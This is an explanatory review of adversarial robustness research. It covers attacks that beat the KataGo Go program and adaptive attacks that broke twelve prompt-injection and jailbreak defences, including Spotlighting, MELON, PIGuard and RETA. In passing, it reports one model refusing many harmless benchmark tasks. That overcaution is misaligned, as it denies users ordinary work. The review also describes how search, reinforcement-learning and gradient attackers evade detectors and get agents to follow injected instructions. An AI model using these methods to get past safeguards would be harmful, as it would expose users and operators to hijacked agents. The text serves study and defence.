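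### Hand-written positions in KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way to start 0.08% of its self-play games. Wu later added examples found by online players, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This is adversarial training with positions written by people instead of attacks generated during training.

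The training worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Without search, the network still lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the defended networks. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. The adversary still used a cyclic attack, with small changes in execution.

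Four of the five researchers on Tseng's team had worked on the original attack. They tested KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much adversarial training as the May version. A cyclic adversary, fine-tuned further, won 91% of games at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536.

They also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found a different weakness and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently as a setup for capturing one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's groups survives when it should have died. The attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits, but training on the hand-written positions gave little protection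 against it because they all concerned rings of stones.

Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which builds larger rings. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

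*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for both studies, describes how Pelrine copied these attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. With the earlier cyclic variant, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He reproduced the gift attack only at one visit.

In their 2025 study, Tseng and colleagues summarised the retest of this defence as a rise in the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute. They did not give a visit count for the 92%. The 8% matches the compute used for the adversary with the larger ring, which won 75% at 4,096 visits, so the 92% was probably measured at a lower visit count.

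### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues reasoned that a program might become robust if it trained against new attacks until none were left. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the program to resist the latest adversary. The program played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved program.

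After nine rounds, the program won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits against the last adversary it had practised on. It had become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the 2022 version when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

The ninth adversary, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary had developed alongside the program, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one. They started it from the early version that did not use the cyclic attack and gave it no access to the program's intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with just under 5% of the program's training compute. Another adversary, started from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits.

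Every successful adversary used a ring, but the shape of the ring or of the group inside it varied. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against. The program learned to handle each variant it trained on but did not become reliable against the next. Its high scores against earlier adversaries therefore reflected train-test overlap.

The training attacks were also often weak. In rounds five to eight, the adversaries trained only against versions of the program using 64 visits or fewer, because progress was slow and computing time was limited.

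Tseng and colleagues both built this defence and found its failure. They trained the program against the adversaries from the nine rounds and made separate ones for the test, much as Mintun and colleagues recommend for image corruptions. Other designers could do the same, but the test can take more computing than the training. The program's own training over the nine rounds took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), while the new adversary that won 81% took 1,401, or nearly four years on a single processor. Most of the team had also broken KataGo once before, and other designers may lack that experience.

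### A different kind of network

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they analysed the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch. They estimate that it is as strong as top professionals at 32,768 visits and stronger than any human at 65,536.

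The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also beat a small convolutional program that the team had trained in a similar way, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. Convolution alone therefore cannot explain the vulnerability, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

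*ResTNet* (2024) describes a Go network that mixes the two designs and reduced the success rate of a known cyclic adversary from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a static attack, but it does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but no tests against adversaries. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the areas where Go programs still struggle.

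### How much computing an attack takes

Each of these defences failed, in that a new adversary could beat the program at some level of search. But some made attacks require much more computation, which a pass-or-fail result does not show.

The usual theoretical measure is exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a program than it would against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for full-size Go because there are too many possible positions. Training an adversary gives only a lower limit on exploitability.

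Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring the attacker's training cost. In slightly simplified notation:

C(π, w) = the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share w of games against π

The adversary may use no more computation per move than the program π. A successful attack gives an upper limit on C, because someone may later find an attack that gives a lower limit. If the attacker can copy the program's parameters, C is zero at w = 50%, since a program wins half its games against itself.

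The table shows adversaries' win rates in per cent at different levels of search by the program under attack. Training totals include the training of the earlier adversary from which each one started. A dash means the study gives no exact figure.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Adversary's GPU-days | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 2,223 | – | 97 | – |
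| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 3,378 | – | 47 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,476 | 91 | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with larger ring | 3,671 | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | New, from early version | 1,401 | 81 | 4 | – |
| After nine rounds | New, from original cyclic | 2,434 | 91 | 5 | – |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 7,337 | – | 59 | 42 |
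| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 2,632 | – | – | 78 |

The adversaries all used 600 visits, slightly more than the programs did at 512, but their networks were much smaller. To check whether the extra search explained the high win rates at 512 visits, Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits. The gift adversary and the two new ones still won between 55% and 91% of games.

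The nine rounds made the biggest difference at 4,096 visits. Before them, an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days won 97% of games. Afterwards, an adversary trained with slightly more compute won only 5%, and the one that won 59% had used 3.3 times as much. But at 256 visits, a new adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had reached that level against undefended KataGo. A user who runs the program with little search would therefore benefit much less from the defence.

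The new adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits might rise with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly learned a strategy that worked at high search. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the new adversaries would make a similar jump if trained longer. The ninth adversary's success shows that the program still had weaknesses at 4,096 visits.

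Percentages of compute can mislead because they depend on what is counted. The "under 5%" figure includes the 21,681 GPU-days of KataGo's original training in the defended program's compute. The nine rounds, excluding the last adversary, took 4,392 GPU-days, and the new adversary took about a third of that. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, so its attacker used 467% as much compute, most of it inherited from the original adversary.

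The 8% figure for the first defence has the same problem. It appears to compare 1,448 GPU-days of fine-tuning with the 18,412 that KataGo's whole training run used after the first hand-written positions were added. But well under 1% of the self-play games started from such positions. If those games used about as much compute as the others, the defensive training took less than 184 GPU-days, far less than the attack.

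In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Tseng and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to withstand every attack and an attacker needs only one that works.

### Fresh attackers in other games

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, since playing only copies of itself does little to push a program to explore unusual strategies. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, league training and PSRO, in another two-player game. The researchers froze each finished policy and trained an exploiter against it. Policies trained with these methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained for a single player,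 but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every policy.

Designers can also use fresh attackers to measure progress during development. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes how the developers of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained separate attackers against frozen versions of it. The attackers gained an average of about 1.0 unit per round against a version with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against versions with much more training. Solly had become harder for this kind of attacker to exploit, though a stronger one might still win more than 0.25.

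## Twelve language model defences retested with adaptive attacks

People attack language models for two main purposes. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that the model will follow them when it reads the material for the user. The danger is greatest with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and calendars. An agent that follows the hidden instructions may forward private documents or delete files.

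An injected instruction can look harmless. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is ordinary from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's document. A defence against prompt injection therefore has to check who gave an instruction as well as its content.

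### Why designers reused old attacks

Researchers usually score these defences by attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Many designers measured it with a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft wrote 1,000 documents containing variations of a single attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with one keyword. The keyword made success easy to check. Their defence, Spotlighting, cut the success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

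Testers use fixed lists partly because searching for new attacks takes a lot of computation or expensive labour. Gradient attacks work reliably on images and take little computation, but they are harder to use on text because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a tiny amount. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps the tokens (word fragments) of a short string one at a time and keeps the swaps that help. With its usual settings, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people often find better attacks, but hiring them is expensive.

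A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a standard prompt injection on GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, without any added defence. The injection never succeeded, but attacks developed specifically against the model succeeded in 75% of cases. If the standard injection were the only test, a defence that did nothing would get a perfect score on that model.

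### How Nasr and colleagues chose the defences

Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations released their results in October 2025 and published the paper at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in 2026. The group included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had earlier broken many image defences.

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so their results do not give a failure rate for the whole field. They left out defences in which an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, and their results therefore provide little evidence about whether that approach is secure. Injected text cannot alter such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

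The twelve defences belong to four families. Prompting defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can recognise it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO adds a passage its designers optimised against a collection of jailbreaks.

Training defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers trains it to produce gibberish when it encounters harmful content. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) insert an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of a text, then train the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the inserted instruction.

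Filtering defences use a separate detector to block suspicious inputs or outputs. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth filter, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

The last family of defences relies on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. The designers trained the detector to be especially easy to hijack, so that it would react to more attacks.

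MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. An agent that takes the same action both times is probably obeying the text it has read instead of the user. MELON raises an alarm if:

sim(c, h) > θ

Here c is any tool call in the normal run, h is any tool call made so far in the second run, sim measures their similarity, and θ is a threshold.

### Propose, score, select and update

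All the attacks in the study follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the most promising texts to guide the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop and chose those they thought most likely to work against each defence.

The gradient version was GCG, which they used only against RPO. They think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommend the other three versions.

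In the reinforcement learning version, a language model without safety training writes the attacks. It receives the published description of the defence and makes an attempt in each of five rounds per session, receiving the response and its score after each one. After 32 sessions on each case, training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make successful strategies more likely. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker failed at first, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defence worked. The attacker then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

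In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrites earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best attempts for further rewriting and stops after at most 800 queries to the target.

In the human version, people write the attacks and revise them after seeing what the agent does.

### Results for the twelve defences

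The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Most of the agent results come from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent carries out a user's task and encounters an injected instruction to do something else. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests. A dash marks a case with no comparable figure for fixed attacks.

| Defence | Benchmark | Attack | What the attacker sees | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
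|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs | 1 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs | 4 | 99 |
| RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities, published design | – | 98 |
| RPO | HarmBench | Gradient | Full access | – | 96 |
| Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities, published design | – | 100 |
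| StruQ | Alpaca | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities, published design | – | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs | 2 | 96 |
| Protect AI Detector | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs, detector's score | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs, detector's score | 26 | 94 |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs, detector's score | 0 | 71 |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs, detector's score | 28 | 90 |
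| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities, published design | Near 0 | Over 80 |
| MELON | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs | 23 | 76 |
| MELON | AgentDojo | Search | Outputs, published design | 23 | 95 |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, which was about the same as an undefended model's. The filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON protected Meta's Llama-3.3 70B.

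Nasr and colleagues report that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the two prompting defences on AgentDojo, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, from as low as 1% to above 95%. The lowest figures make the defences look stronger than they are, because they come from a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, 21% against Prompt Sandwiching and 30% with no defence.

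The Spotlighting result may also not apply to every version of the method. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks text with delimiters. Hines and colleagues had advised against this version, partly because an attacker who learned the prompt could insert delimiters of their own. On one model in the Microsoft tests, delimiters only halved the attack success rate. The lowest rates came from putting a marker between all the words or encoding the whole document.

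Those versions may have gaps too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google paper, describes a test of markers placed every eight characters. The paper attributes most of the markers' effect to breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, and predicts that they would work poorly in some languages.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a 0.32% success rate for four known attacks on GPT-4o when MELON was combined with a prompting defence. The retest used MELON alone and a different model, so the two figures are for different systems. An attacker who knew the design could write instructions that the agent would follow only in the normal run, so the second run would contain nothing to match.

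Other researchers have confirmed some of these failures. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural weakness in Data Sentinel's approach of checking for a known answer. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop), AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence called DRIFT, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

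Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had already reached 100% success against Circuit Breakers by altering the numbers that represent each token inside the model. An ordinary user cannot alter those numbers, but the designers had claimed robustness to such attacks. The retest by Nasr and colleagues used only text, so it is more relevant to models that people use through a website.

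MetaSecAlign's designers, Chen and colleagues, now accept that their defence can be broken. In a later revision of their paper, they report that the GCG attack succeeded 47.1% of the time against their defended Llama-3.3 70B on another benchmark, down from 98.1% without the defence. They also cite the retest and write that prompt injection "is not solved".

### How much protection the defences added

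A defence may lower an attack's success rate even if the rate remains high. The next table therefore gives the search attack's success rates against three models, with and without each defence. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the user's task when nobody was attacking. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack on GPT-5 Mini | Attack on Llama-3.3 70B | User tasks completed by Gemini |
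|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 47 | 99 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95 | 69 | 100 | 73 |
| Protect AI Detector | 90 | 81 | 94 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 75 | 99 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 | 61 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 90 | 56 | 82 | 59 |
| MELON | 89 | 71 | 95 | 58 |

PIGuard gave the most consistent protection, reducing attack success by 26 to 39 percentage points. It also nearly halved the share of tasks that Gemini completed, because it often mistook harmless text for an attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

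They also conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, but the GPT-5 Mini results are less clear. Spotlighting reduced attack success on that model from 75% to 47%, more than the choice of 80 scenarios would easily explain. But the team ran only one search per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. Repeating the searches would show whether the improvement is real.

MetaSecAlign's training did little to stop the search attack, which succeeded against ordinary Llama-3.3 70B in every scenario and against the trained version in 96%. The benefit had seemed much larger under the fixed attack, which succeeded 35% of the time on the ordinary model and 5% on the trained one. (The 2% in the earlier table is the designers' own figure for the full benchmark.) Nasr and colleagues warn that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks may overfit, learning to resist those attacks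 but not new ones.

### People compared with automated search

Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest to attack agents in AgentDojo. They could watch an agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so entrants had a reason to keep shortening an attack after it worked.

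They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while each scenario was solved by at least one person.

This comparison favours people, because many of them worked independently on each scenario while the program had only one run. Three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly better than the program (by about two scenarios), and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its size.

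The contest also shows why the share of successful attempts is a poor way to compare defences. For each of five defences, the organisers set the same task on six models, with and without the defence. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the defence than without. Different people may have entered each challenge, and anyone who found a working attack could submit many variations of it, so these results don't necessarily mean that the defences helped attackers.

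MELON was the exception. It reduced the share of successful attempts on five of the six models, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. People could still bypass it, but most of their attempts failed.

### Errors in automatic grading

AgentDojo can check whether an agent sent an email to the attacker. A jailbreak is harder to score, because scoring it requires judging whether the model's answer is actually harmful. Researchers usually use another model for this, either a classifier built for the purpose or a general chatbot.

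Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared such graders' verdicts with people's judgements of 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier had a precision (the share of responses marked harmful that are harmful) of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful responses that the grader catches) of 0.974. Three chatbots had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94 and recalls between 0.06 and 0.65.

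The number of successes that a grader reports for each real one is:

reported successes / real successes = recall / precision

By this formula, the HarmBench classifier would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones, while the chatbot with the lowest recall would report only six or seven. A designer could make a weak defence look excellent by choosing that chatbot as the grader.

Attacks look stronger than they are when an automatic grader makes the opposite error and marks harmless responses as harmful. In a study described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses to attacks that one automatic grader had marked harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437 (22%). Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses, partly because a grader had already misjudged every harmless response in it. Graders would probably do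 better on a selection that included obvious refusals.

A grader's false alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader marks any response harmful. With so many attempts, a false alarm becomes likely even if the model never gives real help. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before the researchers corrected for the grader's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

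In the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement learning attacker's reward included the HarmBench classifier's score, so the attacker may have learned to fool the classifier instead of the model. This could affect both results. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar problem with StruQ, where the attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, so they checked all the attacks by hand. The two jailbreak results depend heavily on those checks, while the AgentDojo results depend mainly on whether the agent took a particular action.

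### Eight agent defences retested earlier in 2025

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar pattern seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 injection cases, using agents based on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included a Protect AI detector, prompt sandwiching, paraphrasing the untrusted text and training on failed attacks. Two of the eight did not suit the Llama agent's format, which left 14 combinations of agent and defence.

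The attacks had white-box access to both the agent and the defence. Most used GCG to add an optimised string to the injected instruction. To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues combined two goals:

L = α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(detect)

The first loss is low when the agent is likely to carry out the attacker's instruction, and the second is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner combined a classifier and its detector in much the same way to break image defences.

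The Protect AI detector caught 61% of the ordinary injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones written for the Vicuna agent and 10% of those written for the Llama agent. Across all 14 combinations, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time. Ordinary injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent, and the defences usually reduced these rates.

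Part of this increase comes from adding any optimised string, even one not adapted to the defence. For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues separated this effect from that of adapting the string. One defence blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, as it usually does to GCG's meaningless strings. Strings optimised without regard to this filter succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 22% on the Llama agent, while strings written to look more natural succeeded 76% and 61% of the time. Against the other defence, paraphrasing, adapting the attack raised success from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

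The study covered only small models and tested each defence on its own. Zhan and colleagues point out that several defences together might provide more protection. Nasr and colleagues later reported that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

### Whether the attackers were too strong

Real attackers have limited time, and a company is unlikely to show them its detector's confidence score. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks under equal limits on the number of queries because each query costs money and repeated suspicious requests may attract attention. Zhu and colleagues designed MELON on the assumption that the attacker could not see the agent's inputs or outputs. The search program and the contest entrants both saw what the agent did, so both fell outside that threat model.

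Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle that the attacker knows the design, and also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. A good cipher can withstand such an attacker because breaking it would take far more computing power than anyone has. A defence that fails after a day of computation on a group of graphics processors offers no comparable protection.

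The paper's results also suggest that the attacks needed fairly little effort. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The search had a 76% success rate against MELON without any information about how the defence worked, and contest participants did not know which defences they faced. Limiting queries and keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only some of the attacks.

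The objection about feedback is harder to dismiss, because someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger does not usually see how the stranger's agent responds. If the agent is a public product, an attacker could practise on their own account, but would still have to guess what the victim will ask it to do. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the attacks on filters while withholding the detector's score, so it is unclear how much the score helped.

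A fuller test would report how much more effort an attacker needs against each defence. PIGuard, for example, raised the median number of queries in successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a set of testing tools, points out that language models have no natural equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images. The tools therefore record queries and running time, and separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it until it works.

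Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence. Their results for the fixed attack support this more for some filters than for others. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI Detector halved it, but PromptGuard reduced it by only four percentage points and Model Armor by two.

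Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not enough. Willison compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands separate from data, and Willison argues that databases would be unsafe if that protection worked only 99% of the time. An attacker who finds an attack in the remaining 1% can use it repeatedly.

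Language models receive commands and data as one stream of text, so training or filtering alone may never meet that standard. A company that runs an agent can reduce its losses with a filter that stops careless attackers, but it should not give the agent access to anything it can't risk losing to a determined attacker.

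## Prompt injection defences published in 2026 and how their authors tested them

Designers who published in 2026 could read Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defences before choosing their own attacks. One team tested its new defence, RETA, with six adaptive attacks. Another tested its new defence, RAISED, with static attacks and limited its claims to those attacks. Two papers are too few to show which practice is more common.

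### AgentDojo as a test

Both teams relied mainly on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues had also used. Its 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals are divided among office work, banking, Slack messaging and travel booking. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 cases. A program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The first check detects agents that are hard to hijack only because they stop work at the first odd sentence.

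The AgentDojo benchmark comes with its own attack templates, which now rarely work on the strongest models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a version of all 949 cases on GPT-5.5 without any added defence, and no attack succeeded. On Claude Fable 5, 1.5% succeeded. They warn that these low rates may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since large-scale red-teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail) has succeeded against every frontier model it covered. Fable 5 also refused many harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associates the setting with attacks.

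### How RETA trains an agent

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RETA, which trains an agent to reason before it acts. After reading new material, the agent points out anything that tries to divert it from the user's request. It then checks that its next action follows from that request alone, which an attacker cannot change by rewording the injection.

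An attacker model first practises writing injections against the undefended agent, and the agent then trains on the injections that worked. The agent earns equal rewards for not carrying out the attacker's instruction and for finishing the user's task, plus a reward up to half the size of either for sound reasoning.

The team had first tried an attacker that earned rewards only for success. It kept returning to two templates, and training on its output made the agent worse at resisting one unseen family of attacks, which succeeded 25.7% of the time before the training and 30.7% after. RETA's attacker therefore earns an extra reward for novelty:

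r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

Another language model scores each new injection from 1 to 5 (s) by how fully the strategies already collected explain it. A familiar attack (s = 5) gets no bonus, and an entirely new one (s = 1) gets a bonus of 1.

He et al. took some care to limit overlap between training and testing. The agent trained on shopping, software and daily-life tasks, none of them from AgentDojo's four settings, and the static attacks in the test came from different families than those in training.

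### Static and adaptive attacks on seven older defences

He and colleagues also tested seven older defences that Nasr and colleagues had retested. They used two small open models, five families of static attack and six adaptive attacks. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of the most successful attack of each kind.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
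|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 3.1 | 35.0 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 20.0 |
| RETA | 3.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

For the seven older defences on Qwen, the static figures average 21.7% and the adaptive ones 41.8%. The gap on Llama is smaller, at 11.5 points, and it varies greatly between defences. Prompt Sandwiching's results hardly changed on either model, while PIGuard lost almost all its apparent protection. PIGuard looked better than Prompt Sandwiching in the static tests but did worse in the adaptive tests on both models.

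### Forty cases chosen because they were vulnerable

The static and adaptive figures come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so for each model they picked 40 cases in which at least one of six simple templates had already hijacked the undefended agent. A defence might well do worse on these 40 cases even against the same static attacks, and the paper doesn't report static rates for them.

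The undefended agent provides a rough check because it had no defence for an attacker to adapt to. Its highest rate still rose by 11.3 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama, so perhaps half of the average gap on Qwen comes from more vulnerable cases or generally stronger attacks.

PIGuard's rise is much larger than that, but the missing rates still matter. On Qwen, the best static attack beat PIGuard in 24 of 420 cases, and the best adaptive attack beat it in 20 of 40. If all 20 of those cases were also among the 24, the adaptive attack achieved nothing new. Such a large overlap is unlikely, and a complete overlap is impossible on Llama, where the static attack succeeded in 13 cases and the adaptive attack in 14. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would settle the question and take little compute.

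### Six adaptive attacks that the designers also chose

RETA kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10% on both models. The highest rate, 7.5%, is three successes in 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 20%. A real attacker could also try all six attacks in turn. Depending on how far the successes overlap, at least one attack succeeds in three to seven of the 40 cases on Qwen and in two to nine on Llama, so the combined rate could be as high as 22.5%.

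These low rates are reassuring only if the attacks were strong, and there are signs they were not. He and colleagues selected 40 cases in which at least one of six simple templates hijacked the undefended agent, yet the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of cases on Qwen and 35% on Llama. Most of the attacks came from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the four with a stated budget used between 80 and 260 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues, with a stronger attacking model and a larger budget, had beaten MELON and MetaSecAlign about 95% of the time on a larger Llama model, whereas no attack in He and colleagues' test beat either defence more than about a third of the time.

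The attackers may also have known too little about the defence. In the threat model of He and colleagues, the attacker can know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. But their most successful attack, a genetic search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' search program, used a description that covers only what the attacker can observe and omits how RETA works. An attacker who knew the design might try to make the injected action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

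Three of the six attacks train an attacker by reinforcement learning, as RETA's own training does. On Qwen, these three succeeded in one of 120 attempts against RETA, and the three search-based attacks succeeded in six. On Llama, the counts were four and five. RETA may resist attackers like the one it was trained against slightly better than others, but these counts are too small to tell.

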